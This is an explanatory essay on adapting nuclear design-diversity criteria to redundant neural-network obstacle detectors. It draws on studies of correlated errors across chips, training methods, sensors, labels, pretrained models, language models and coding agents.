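Running a detector on a second chip that rounds differently would correct few of its misses. As a rough calculation, suppose the detector reports a pedestrian when its confidence exceeds 0.5, and moving it to another chip changes the confidence by at most 0.001. The second chip can correct a miss only if the original confidence was between 0.499 and 0.5. If the detector misses 200 pedestrians and their confidences are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, an average of only 0.4 pedestrians will fall in that range,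 so the detector will miss nearly all the same pedestrians on both chips.

Preckshot urged caution even when two computers were different, because a portable program could run on both. Machine learning tools now make it routine to move a network between chips. Two copies of one network, one on a microprocessor and one on a programmable logic chip, could therefore score 0.83 as "different approaches" and still miss the same obstacles.

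Reducing numerical precision far enough changes the function a network computes. Doran and Reif tested networks that read handwritten digits and store each weight in only one or two bits, and varied the number of bits for activations, the values passed between layers. Their published rates for 10,000 test digits show how many each pair of networks misread.

| Pair | Misread by the first | Misread by the second | Misread by both |
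|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 1-bit weights and activations; convolutional, 2-bit weights and activations | 42 | 39 | 27 |
| Convolutional, 1-bit weights and activations; fully connected, 1-bit weights and activations | 42 | 160 | 25 |

Changing the precision left about as many shared errors as changing the architecture, because the fully connected network was much less accurate. A difference of two digits could easily be chance. More importantly, the versions came from separate training runs, so retraining may have changed the errors more than the arithmetic did. An engineer who rounds the weights of a finished network can expect less diversity than this unless the rounding is severe.

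A different supplier doesn't guarantee a different product either. Preckshot pointed out that two suppliers may buy the same circuit boards from one manufacturer and relabel them. Something similar may happen with language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the models were directly related.

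### Training methods, seeds and software frameworks

Preckshot ranks different algorithms, logic and program architecture highest among the software criteria. In a learned channel, the program that runs the network is generic, and most of the logic is in the weights. The closest equivalent is therefore a different method of setting those weights, such as another optimisation procedure or another loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce).

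SimCLR, one of the models in the ImageNet comparison, has a different training objective. It first learns to recognise that two altered versions of a photograph come from the same original, and only then learns from labels. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues call this a different "framework", meaning the training objective and not a software package. SimCLR and ResNet-50 are both wrong on 17.6% of photographs, compared with 19.4% for two ResNet-50s with different random starts. Changing the architecture reduces shared errors by about as much. However, only two models in the study represent a change of objective, and SimCLR's later training on ImageNet labels may have made it more like the others.

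Label smoothing, a smaller change to the loss function that trains a network to be less certain of each answer, has a smaller effect. At a setting of 0.1, the correlation between the network's failures and those of the original ResNet-50 is 0.76, almost the same as for a new random start. At 0.6 it falls to 0.71, the same as for DenseNet-121. The top software criterion therefore keeps its rank if "algorithm" refers to training, but an analyst can't assume that every change to the training algorithm matters. ALIGN's much lower correlation of 0.37 comes from a pairing that also differs in training data, so it can't be attributed to the objective alone.

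The nuclear criteria have no counterpart to the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and other chance elements of its training. Compiling a conventional program twice produces the same logic, but training a network twice can produce different weights and some different mistakes. Engineers use this in deep ensembles, where they train several networks with the same architecture from different seeds and average their predictions.

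The weights alone are a poor guide to how diverse such networks are. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Stanislav Fort and colleagues examined methods that save effort by sampling several sets of weights from a limited region instead of training each network separately. The resulting networks had different weights but behaved similarly.

Running one trained model several times with some randomness in its answers is even cheaper, but most failures may recur. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) gave six models that interpret images and text the same path-following puzzles in three separate runs. Error consistency between runs ranged from 0.64 for Kimi-K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V. When two runs of a model both failed on a puzzle, they gave the same wrong sequence of colours in 42–74% of cases. Chance could hardly explain this, because there were so many possible sequences.

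Timing and order of execution come second in Preckshot's list. Two conventional programs that run their tasks in different orders may not reach a dangerous state at the same moment. In a trained network, a different order of calculation usually affects only the rounding. The order of the training examples could matter more, because each batch adjusts weights that earlier batches have already changed. Doran and Reif found that changing this order did not affect the output, but they tested only one easy task. This criterion probably deserves a lower rank for learned errors, unless an analyst counts the random seed under it.

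The last two criteria are a different operating system and a different programming language. For neural networks, the closest equivalent is a different framework for defining and training networks, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. Moving a trained network from one framework to another leaves its formula and weights unchanged. Training a new network in the second framework with the same architecture, data and settings produces different weights, but for much the same reason as a new seed does.

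Preckshot ranked programming languages last because modern languages were becoming more alike and programmers could often mix them in one program. The same is true of today's frameworks, which often run their heavy calculations in the same library from the chip's maker, so a fault in that library could affect both channels. The criterion's low rank is therefore right, though using two frameworks can still protect against a bug in one of them.

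### Accuracy and shared mistakes

Networks make fewer mistakes as they improve, but the remaining ones may be more alike. Kim and colleagues examined this with two public sets of multiple-choice results, covering 349 language models on Hugging Face and 71 on Stanford's Helm. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

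They then used regression to separate the influences on this agreement. On Hugging Face, sharing a base architecture added 7.6 percentage points, and coming from the same company added 6.6. More accurate models also agreed more, even after they controlled for these factors. If two models from different companies are both one standard deviation more accurate than average, their predicted agreement rises from 60% to 74% on Helm, but only from about 40% to 45% on Hugging Face.

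This result is consistent with more accurate models failing together less often. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and both wrong on 8%, and they choose the same wrong answer in 40% of those joint failures. They share a wrong answer on 3.2% of questions. Two better models are each wrong on 5% and both wrong on 3%, but they choose the same wrong answer in 75% of their joint failures, so they share a wrong answer on about 2.3% of questions. The better pair is safer overall, but a system that compares the two answers will miss 75% of its joint failures, compared with 40% for the weaker pair.

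Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error, and this would happen more often with accurate models.

Large overlaps also appear outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In forecasting, a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation. The lower correlation among people suggests that surprise isn't the whole explanation, although people also make more individual errors, which would reduce their correlation.

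Evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Horia Mania and colleagues that accurate models rarely make mistakes that weaker models avoid. If that were always true, a weaker network would be nearly useless as a backup. But when Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined ResNet-50 with a version of CLIP that was only 63% accurate, accuracy rose from about 76% to 78%. CLIP had learned from different data with a different objective, and it got some photographs right that ResNet-50 got wrong.

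Doran and Reif's digit readers show the opposite pattern, with less correlated failures in the more accurate networks. The failures of two versions of the fully connected network, each wrong on about 1.5% of digits, have a correlation of 0.81. For pairs of convolutional versions, which are wrong on less than 0.5%, the correlation is between 0.53 and 0.67. The convolutional figures depend on about 25 shared errors per pair, so they are only a weak counterexample.

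The nuclear criteria do not include accuracy. If engineers replace both networks in a pair with more accurate ones, the diversity score can stay the same while joint failures become fewer and the remaining ones harder to detect by comparing outputs.

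## Signal and functional diversity in neural networks

Two networks built in different ways may still receive the same image and perform the same task on it. Signal diversity means that channels measure different things, and functional diversity means that they take different actions to keep people safe. Both should apply to neural networks more directly than design, equipment or software diversity, because a camera and a radar respond to different physical effects whatever program interprets their data. The benefit depends on the weather, how engineers combine the data, and what information each network needs for its task.

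### What each channel measures

All three of Preckshot's signal criteria have counterparts in obstacle detection.

| Criterion | Nuclear example | Obstacle detection |
|---|---|---|
| Different quantities, different physical effects | Pressure and neutron flux | A camera image and a radar echo |
| Different quantities, same effect | Pressure and water level, both from differential-pressure sensors | Colour and stereo depth, both from visible light |
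| Same quantity, separate similar sensors | Two sets of four water-level sensors | Two identical cameras |

A camera records visible light, while a car radar emits radio waves about 4 mm long and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them, so the radar also works in the dark. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives two more examples of conditions that can affect one sensor but not the other: mud on a camera lens, and large metal plates on the road that disrupt a radar.

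LiDAR is harder to classify because it measures distance, as radar does, but uses light. At night it supplies its own light, so pairing it with a camera seems to meet the top criterion. In fog, however, both sensors need light to get through the same air. In a standard model, fog multiplies a distant object's contrast by exp(−σd), where d is the distance and σ depends on how strongly the fog scatters light. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) simulates LiDAR faults with a factor of exp(−2σd), because the laser pulse travels out and back.

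Fog with a visibility of 100 m reduces contrast to 2% at that distance. For an object 50 m away, the camera keeps 14% of the contrast, and the LiDAR echo has 2% of its clear-air strength. The formulas are too simple to predict the range of a real LiDAR, but they show how one property of the air weakens both signals. An analyst could reasonably give this pair more credit for darkness than for fog, but the scoring method doesn't allow that distinction.

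Colour and stereo depth have more in common. A stereo system finds the same point in two images and calculates its distance from the shift between them. It can detect an object of unfamiliar colour or shape that a network relying on appearance might miss. But a white lorry against a bright sky gives the colour network little contrast and the stereo calculation few details to match. If the colour network uses one of the two stereo cameras, dirt on that lens can also cause both to fail.

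### Experiments with different inputs

The easiest way to vary a network's input is to alter the image. In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, Machida (2019) compared altering the image with changing the model, starting from a small convolutional network. One test added two other learning algorithms, a random forest and a support vector machine. Another added two networks with different architectures. In the last, the original network also classified copies of each image that Machida had shifted, rotated by 20 degrees or overlaid with random noise.

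The table gives the number of test images that every version got wrong, calculated from the published coverage figures.

| Versions | Handwritten digits (of 10,000) | Belgian traffic signs (of 2,520) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network and image only | 109 | 130 |
| Three learning algorithms | 66 | 86 |
| Three network architectures | 29 | 64 |
| One network, four versions of the image | 43 | 87 |

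Altering the image removed a third of the shared errors on traffic signs and more than half on digits, without new training. Changing the architecture worked better on both. Altering the image did not help with stop signs. The network misread the same 3 of the 45 stop signs in the original and every altered copy, whereas another architecture read all 45 correctly. The network read only 13 stop signs correctly in all four versions, so a system that required agreement would have rejected most of the 45.

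Doran and Reif rotated 11 images of the digit 8 that their network had misclassified. The network classified all of them correctly at some angle, and 10 of them at about 340 degrees. This has limited use in a working system, because without the right answer there is no way to tell which angle to trust.

An altered copy of an image also contains no new measurement. If glare hides a pedestrian, rotating the image won't reveal them. Altered copies therefore don't meet even the lowest signal criterion, which requires separate sensors.

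Two cameras side by side meet a signal diversity criterion, but the second camera added little in Nagao and Machida's driving simulation. By the same rough calculation as for their pairs of models, the first two views were wrong together at least 4.1 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. None of the 21 pairs of different models had a higher minimum. However, Nagao and Machida scored every camera against the central view, which understates the value of the others. The same detector's mean average precision was 0.522 from the centre but 0.206 from the leftmost camera.

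Larger differences in viewpoint may matter more. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained five networks to recognise three-dimensional digits, with each network viewing them from a different angle. They also trained five networks on identical images of handwritten letters.

| | Same images (letters) | Different views (3D digits) |
|---|---|---|
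| Accuracy of each network | About 91% | 70–82% |
| Average correlation of failures | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| All five wrong | 4% | 3% |

The networks with different views were much less accurate individually, but all five failed together slightly less often. The rate at which all five failed was still roughly 30 times the 0.09% or so expected if their failures had been independent. The two groups also had different tasks, so the comparison is uneven. Some of the drop in correlation may come from the weaker networks making more scattered mistakes.

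A correlation of 0.24 is still high for a safety argument. When two channels are equally reliable and rarely fail, the correlation is approximately the share of one channel's failures that the other repeats, so at 0.24 each channel repeats about a quarter of the other's failures. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that the lowest correlation they observed would cut the amount of test data needed by a factor of ten at most. They also tried penalising networks during training for sharing mistakes, which helped slightly when the networks received the same images but not when they received different views.

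### Weather that affects every sensor

None of these experiments used different kinds of sensor. Research on driving in bad weather does use them, but it mostly measures detection accuracy rather than how often two separate channels fail together.

Possenti and colleagues say that rain, snow, ice, airborne dust and dirt on the sensor's cover can degrade cameras, LiDAR and radar. Rain, for example, scatters light, weakens radio waves and leaves water on the radar's cover. They list fog as a problem only for cameras and LiDAR, and consider radar highly resilient to bad weather overall.

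Other papers differ on how well radar withstands bad weather. *RAF* (2026) reports that both LiDAR and radar return far fewer points in bad weather. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites studies in which fog and rain had a negligible effect on radar but a moderate to severe one on cameras and LiDAR. Both can be right, since radio waves may pass easily through fog but not through wet snow packed on the sensor's cover. The second paper adds simulated weather to its camera and LiDAR data but leaves the radar data unchanged, because no validated model of radar degradation was available. This choice is sensible, but it means the benchmark can't reveal weather that would make all three sensors fail.

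The disagreement matters a great deal for a camera and radar pair. Suppose it snows 5% of the time, and the two channels fail independently within each kind of weather. In clear weather, the camera channel misses 0.5% of obstacles and the radar channel 1%. In snow, the camera channel misses 20%.

| Radar channel's miss rate in snow | Both miss, over all weather | Ratio to independence |
|---|---|---|
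| 1% | 0.015% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.105% | 4.9 |

If snow affects the radar too, the pair misses seven times as many obstacles, and about 95% of those misses happen in snow. In a short test in fine weather, the two channels would appear to fail independently.

A sensor that keeps working in bad weather may provide too little detail. *ObsDriveBench* (2026) describes radar as more robust than cameras or LiDAR but limited to coarse geometry. A radar channel may therefore detect an object ahead but be unable to distinguish a pedestrian from a signpost. If engineers set it to ignore weak or ambiguous echoes to avoid false alarms, it will miss some of the same pedestrians as the camera.

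Two sensors can also share a weakness in good weather. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that radar and LiDAR may both miss stationary objects because their algorithms sometimes fail to separate a still object from the background. Both sensors detect the object's reflection, using different physical effects, but the software discards it. The paper concludes that different sensing principles can reduce such shared causes of failure but not eliminate them. Training both networks on labels from one source can also give them a shared weakness.

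### Merging the data too early

Designers can also lose the benefit of different sensors by feeding all their data into one network. Engineers call this early fusion, and it often improves accuracy. For example, a network that receives a faint shape from the camera and a weak radar echo from the same place may detect a pedestrian whom neither sensor would reveal alone.

Fusion, however, conflicts with the nuclear idea of signal diversity. Preckshot required that each measured quantity be able to indicate danger "even if the other parameters fail to be sensed correctly". With early fusion, the radar data can indicate danger only through a network that also uses the camera data, and that network may have learned to give the camera data more weight. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* makes the same objection to combining camera, radar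 and LiDAR in a single sensing channel. The sensors may have overlapping fields of view, but they are no longer independent.

In experiments with *RAF*, adding a camera to existing detectors that combined LiDAR and radar improved their results in normal weather, but in bad weather it brought little gain or made them worse. *RAF* addresses this by weighting the camera data by their estimated reliability. This may make a better detector, but all the data still pass through one final stage, so it counts as one channel. If the camera and radar were separate channels and either could apply the brakes, a useless camera image could not cancel a radar detection.

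A fused network also depends on calibration, which specifies how the camera and LiDAR line up. If a knock shifts the camera, both sensors may still work while the network combines parts of the scene that don't belong together. Possenti and colleagues include this fault among their combined faults and note that fog can make it worse.

Gottschalk and colleagues hold a single network that fuses all the sensors to the same testing requirements as a network with one sensor, so engineers have to test it directly and can't claim any reduction for redundancy. Separate networks whose results are combined afterwards could qualify for a reduction if their failures are rarely correlated.

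If two separate channels can each brake the vehicle and each raises one false alarm per 1,000 km, the vehicle may brake unnecessarily almost twice as often as with one channel. A compromise is to let a fused network drive the vehicle and give the emergency brake a separate radar and network. Sharing the radar would be cheaper, but then its failure could degrade both driving and emergency braking.

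### What each channel does

Two systems are functionally diverse if they do physically different things with overlapping safety effects. Preckshot's example is systems that inject water into a reactor for reasons other than cooling but also help to cool it. His criteria are easier to apply to a driverless train than to a car because the train's path is fixed.

| Criterion | Nuclear example | Driverless train |
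|---|---|---|
| Different underlying mechanism | Inserting control rods and adding boron | Braking and a fence beside the track |
| Different purpose, control logic or means of actuation | Normal rod control and emergency shutdown | Detecting people and checking for clear track |
| Different response time | A second system that acts if the accident persists | Checking a single image and tracking over several seconds |

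A fence keeps people off the track even if every network on the train fails, so it deserves the top rank. An automatic gate that closes when a network detects a train doesn't give the same protection if that network also controls the brakes, because one wrong output can disable both. Using different mechanisms protects against a worn brake or a jammed gate, but it protects against a perception error only if one of the mechanisms needs no trigger, like the fence, or is triggered by something other than that network.

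### Why a different task can help

A network that detects people has to recognise them. It may miss something unfamiliar, such as a person under a blanket or a fallen tree, in which case the train continues. A network that checks for clear track has to recognise rails. If an object hides the rails, the network does not have to identify it, because the absence of visible rails is enough to stop the train. This network can therefore catch unfamiliar obstacles that the first one misses.

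The following example uses invented figures for 1,000 obstacles. It assumes that, within each group, the networks fail independently.

| Type of obstacle | Number | Person detector misses | Track checker misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in an ordinary posture | 900 | 1% | 5% |
| Unusual object covering the rails | 90 | 50% | 5% |
| Low, dark object between the rails | 10 | 100% | 100% |

Each network misses about 6% of the obstacles. Two person detectors with these miss rates would miss about 33 of the same obstacles, compared with about 13 for a person detector and a track checker, even though the track checker is worse at finding ordinary pedestrians.

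Ten of those 13 misses come from the last row, which contains only 1% of the obstacles. Someone in dark clothes lying between the rails may be too faint for the person detector, and the track checker may miss them too because both rails are still in view. If the networks share a camera, glare, darkness or a dirty lens can also make both fail. A shared feature extractor would add further failures that affect both networks.

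The tasks must differ in more than name. In older relay systems, designers sometimes paired a circuit that tripped the reactor when energised with one that tripped it when it lost power. Preckshot noted that this had proved less effective than expected, and that a digital system could imitate it with a single instruction that reverses the output. Similarly, an engineer can turn an obstacle detector into a "clear track" detector by reporting clear track whenever it finds no obstacle, but the second output is then wrong whenever the first is.

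A track checker may also stop the train unnecessarily when snow, leaves or a deep shadow hides the rails. If engineers train it to ignore these, it may learn to ignore some obstacles too. The engineers would have to count the obstacles that both networks miss to know how much of the theoretical benefit remains.

### Slower channels

A channel that follows objects over several images can correct a brief mistake. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* argues that only errors that could lead to a safety incident should count as failures, and gives the example of a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames. At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves less than half a metre during one missed frame.

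Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will often miss the same pedestrian in the next. If misses were independent, a detector that missed an object in 20% of frames would miss it in five consecutive frames only 0.03% of the time. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that scenes remain strongly related over the first metre of travel and are mostly unrelated after 10 metres. At 50 km/h, a car takes about 0.7 seconds to travel 10 metres, which is a long time in an emergency. Even after that distance, a person in an unusual posture will still look unusual, so the detector may miss them again.

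A tracker that receives only the detector's results is not a second channel, because it can't follow an object that the detector never reports. A tracker that uses movement in the raw images would be more useful, because it could detect an unfamiliar moving object without recognising it, but it might miss one that stands still.

Different time scales are more clearly useful when the slow channel acts early. Doran and Reif describe a machine with 12,000 sensors that must switch off within 10 microseconds of becoming unsafe. A learned model can try to predict a failure and shut the machine down sooner, which reduces repair costs. Doran and Reif say that a wrong prediction affects only availability, presumably because the fast switch-off does not depend on the model.

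### Checking the output against physical limits

A simple hand-written program can check whether a network's output is physically possible. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h and a person runs towards it at 10 m/s. At 30 frames per second, the distance between them shrinks by about 0.8 metres per frame. If the network's output puts the person 5 metres closer in the next frame, the program can reject the output and slow the car. It can do the same if a person 10 metres ahead vanishes from the output, or if the output includes a pedestrian 6 metres tall.

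Such limits work best when the output is a physical quantity. In process control, Doran and Reif use a learned model to estimate values from unreliable sensors. The control system can keep the estimates within fixed bounds and ignore any that break a preset rule. For example, if a heater can warm a tank by at most 2°C per minute, an estimated rise of 20°C in one minute must be wrong.

An obstacle detector's most dangerous output is that the road is clear. The monitor can't reject this output as physically impossible, because any road could be clear. If the network never detects a pedestrian, the monitor has no position, speed or height to check, so it can't catch the miss. It can catch an object that the network detects and then loses.

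Checking the network's confidence doesn't solve this problem. Doran and Reif rejected answers when the network's two most likely choices were too close together. This reduced wrong answers only slightly and left more cases undecided. The monitor also needs careful engineering. Preckshot warned that even watchdog timers, which do a much simpler job, had been hard to implement reliably.

The monitor could still receive substantial credit in the nuclear score. If an analyst accepts checking outputs as a different purpose from detecting obstacles, the monitor earns 20 points for functional diversity and another 29 in inherent credit for different algorithms. Together these are worth 0.18 in the normalised score, although the monitor would not catch any pedestrian whom the network had missed from the start.

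The monitor can catch those pedestrians only if it takes its own measurements of the road, as the LiDAR safety monitor on the golf cart does. It is then a second detector, and engineers have to test how often it misses the same obstacles as the network.

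## Human diversity, training data and pretrained models

Human diversity is the last of the six attributes. Different people may introduce different errors into requirements, designs and code. For example, if different technicians calibrate redundant instruments, they are less likely to make the same systematic error in all of them. Preckshot ranked a change of company or management above a change of individual engineers because managers control engineers' resources and work culture.

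Human diversity is the attribute that transfers least well to neural networks, because much of a network's behaviour comes from its training data, its labels and often a pretrained model (a network already trained for a more general purpose). Two companies with separate staff can buy images from the same supplier or download the same pretrained model. Neither nuclear report has a criterion for shared data or pretrained models. Using two companies earns 48 points even if both train on the same images, and a single team earns nothing for training two networks on unrelated data.

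The text of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's NUREG/CR-7007 covers more than its scoring method does. It treats any identical or very similar element that appears in more than one place as a possible source of common-cause failure, unless there is compelling evidence to the contrary. A pretrained model copied into both channels fits this description. Training data serve as a requirement, even though they are not part of the running system. Nobody writes a definition of "pedestrian" for the network, so the labelled examples have to supply one. NUREG/CR-7007 lists errors in the requirements among the three main sources of latent faults.

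Preckshot also warned that diversity is different from quality. A company that has never built a reactor protection system will probably build one differently from an experienced company, but it may make basic errors that the experienced company would avoid. Similarly, a second company with few images and careless labels can provide a network that differs from the first but is too inaccurate to be a useful backup.

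### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Even with hand-written software, using different people gives less protection than one might expect. Preckshot's evidence was an experiment published in 1986 in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program checks simulated radar data against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile.

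Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right outputs in more than 99.9% of tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). In two tests, eight programs failed together.

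Programs written at different universities still shared faults. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault affected programs from both universities. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from California failed all of them too. Given how often each program failed, chance alone would make both fail the same test about 0.3 times in a million tests.

Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent but can give different results once a computer rounds the numbers. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, and forgot that the angle can be 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding, since the specification was clear on these points. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. The most experienced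 real-time programmer in the group made several of the common mistakes.

The students could consult any textbook. Knight and Leveson saw no difference between two students using the same book and two companies doing so. A public collection of labelled images can link two neural networks in a similar way, but more directly, because a programmer may notice that a textbook is wrong, whereas training adjusts a network to reproduce whatever is in the labels.

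### Where two networks can pick up the same mistake

Engineers can look for these links by following each network's development from the first images to the final test.

**Raw data.** If neither channel's training images include people in wheelchairs, both channels may miss them. Li and colleagues name ImageNet and COCO as public image collections that several companies might use for the same task. Records should give the supplier, place, dates and camera for each batch of images. Engineers can also compare the files' cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from each file's contents, to find exact copies. Perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture, will find near copies.

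Collecting each channel's training data separately closes some shared gaps but not others. Suppose a certain kind of obstacle appears in one image in 50,000, and a company collects 100,000 unrelated images. If both channels learn from these images, there is a 14% chance that neither has any training images of the obstacle. If a second company collects its own 100,000 images for the second channel, that chance falls to about 2%. But if both companies film only in summer, neither will have pictures of snowploughs, however many images they collect.

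The ImageNet comparison gives only a rough idea of the benefit in practice. ResNet-50 shared the fewest errors with ALIGN, which differed in both training data and objective, so the effect of the data alone is unknown. Even these two were both wrong more than twice as often as they would be if their failures were independent. A cleaner experiment would train one architecture on two equally large data sets from different collectors and check whether the resulting networks share fewer errors than two networks trained on random halves of a single collection.

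The amount of data that two channels share is also a poor guide to their diversity by itself. Li and colleagues trained eight models to predict house prices, each time leaving out a different input. The models' errors were moderately to strongly correlated, most strongly among models that lacked only an unimportant input. If two companies share their pictures of pedestrians and each adds a million different pictures of empty motorway, most of their data will differ, but their networks will probably still miss the same pedestrians.

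**Labelling instructions.** Suppose two companies instruct their annotators to mark a person only if at least half the body is visible. Even if the annotators follow this rule perfectly, both networks will learn to ignore a child stepping out from behind a parked car. Comparing the two sets of labels won't reveal the problem, because they agree. Engineers have to compare the instructions, including old versions and the answers to annotators' questions. In the 1986 experiment, when a student's question exposed a general flaw in the specification, Knight and Leveson sent the answer to everyone. A contractor that labels images for two companies might do the same, and a bad answer would then affect both data sets.

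**Labels.** Annotators make mistakes even when the instructions are sound. Two networks trained on the same labels learn the same mistakes, so it helps to have a different team label the data for each channel, much as it helps to have different technicians calibrate instruments. Records should identify the annotator, contractor and software used for each label, because two contractors may use the same subcontractor or the same program to suggest labels.

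Engineers can test whether the teams are really separate by having both label the same 10,000 images and asking an expert to check the labels. If each team mislabels 2% of the images independently, both will mislabel about four of the same images. If both mislabel 60 of the same images, the teams either share a source of error or find the same images difficult.

**Pretrained model.** Engineers often fine-tune a pretrained model, adjusting it for their own task with a smaller data set. If the original model can't distinguish a grey coat from a grey road, two networks built on it may both miss the person wearing the coat. Kim and colleagues found that when two of Meta's Llama language models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. One of the two was probably built on a close relative of the other.

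Li and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained image models for different tasks by adding one small trainable layer to each. Models built on VGG16 or VGG19 made fewer errors than those built on ResNet50 or ResNet101 on every task. A pretrained model's strengths and weaknesses can therefore carry over to quite different uses. But the experiment compared average error rates on separate tasks, so it doesn't show whether two networks with the same origin fail on the same image.

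Configuration files and download records usually list the starting model. If engineers left some of its layers unchanged, comparing the weights of the two finished networks will show that those layers are identical. Fine-tuning every layer makes the match harder to see, and a supplier may not disclose the starting model. If two models give the same wrong answers at a very high rate, as the apparently unrelated models from Google and Writer do, that is a good reason to ask the supplier about the models' origins.

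Two networks can also inherit mistakes from a larger model that supplied their training data or training signals, even if neither uses its weights. Companies use large models to generate artificial images, label real ones, or score a smaller model's answers during training. If two companies use the same large model and it fails to detect people lying down, both of their networks may learn to miss them too.

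A network doesn't necessarily copy every mistake in its labels. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained language models on labels that other models had produced. The labelling models were 79.2% accurate on average, and training on their labels raised the other models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%. On questions that the labelling model got wrong but a model trained on correct labels got right, the models trained on the faulty labels still answered 72% correctly. However, they were larger than the models that labelled their data. A small network that learns from a much larger one may copy more of its mistakes.

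The records should name the exact version of every model that generated, labelled or filtered the training data. This is hardest for data from a supplier, who may not know or may not want to say which models were involved.

**Evaluation set.** Engineers use a set of labelled test examples to compare and approve networks. The set affects which faults remain in a network, though it doesn't introduce any. If two companies use the same public test, both will correct the mistakes it exposes and may leave the rest. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of acceptance tests because a common set could have removed the same faults from every program, making shared faults look rarer than they were.

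The problem is worse if the test labels have the same origin as the training labels. Suppose the labelling instructions omitted people on electric scooters. Both networks fail to detect a scooter rider, the test label also records a clear road, and the engineers count two correct answers. The measured rate of coincident failures then excludes a failure that the two channels share. To find such cases, engineers need to trace the test labels as they do the training labels, and have someone who hasn't seen the original instructions relabel a sample.

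### Different companies, similar mistakes

Language models make it possible to test Preckshot's top human criterion, because many companies build them and they can all answer the same questions. In Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice results, sharing a company raised the rate at which two models chose the same wrong answer by only 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. On both sets, models of average accuracy from different companies agreed about 27 points more often than they would have by choosing at random. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs matched vacancies, and compared some of the ratings with their own. In that test, the effect of sharing a company was too small to distinguish from chance.

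The companies probably trained their models on much of the same public text, so these results mainly show how little a change of company achieves when the data overlap, not that the choice of company never matters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests three possible reasons why forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini go wrong on the same questions: overlapping training data, training on human feedback, and the transformer architecture they all use. Its experiment can't separate these explanations.

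Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models using a version of error consistency that accounts for each model's confidence in each answer. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that two models give to the same option, then add up the products for all the options. For example, if one model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. They average this over all questions and then correct for chance agreement. Unlike ordinary error consistency, this measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

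Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. They found that little of this trend was due to good models failing only on hard questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. They also found signs that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, may not be enough to make the mistakes more diverse. These results all come from multiple-choice questions, so they may not apply to longer answers.

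### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them write files, run programs and correct their own errors. The team tried 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, 12 did not produce the required program, 5 produced programs that crashed, and 4 gave wrong outputs.

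| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per program in a million tests | 702 | 387 |
| Tests in which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Such tests expected under independence | 127 | 115 |

The agents' programs failed less often on average. But as The Shape of Code notes, later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 one, so this doesn't show that agents write better programs than people.

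The ratio of observed to expected coincident failures fell from about 10 to 3.7, but one bad program distorts the second figure. That program failed 10,469 tests, more than half of all the individual failures, so many coincidences with it would be expected by chance. Without it, only about 30 coincident failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. The Rust programs alone, which did not include the bad one, had 419.

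The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed exactly the same tests. This is only possible if 16 of the 21 programs all failed the same tests. These 16 included programs in all three languages and from several agents.

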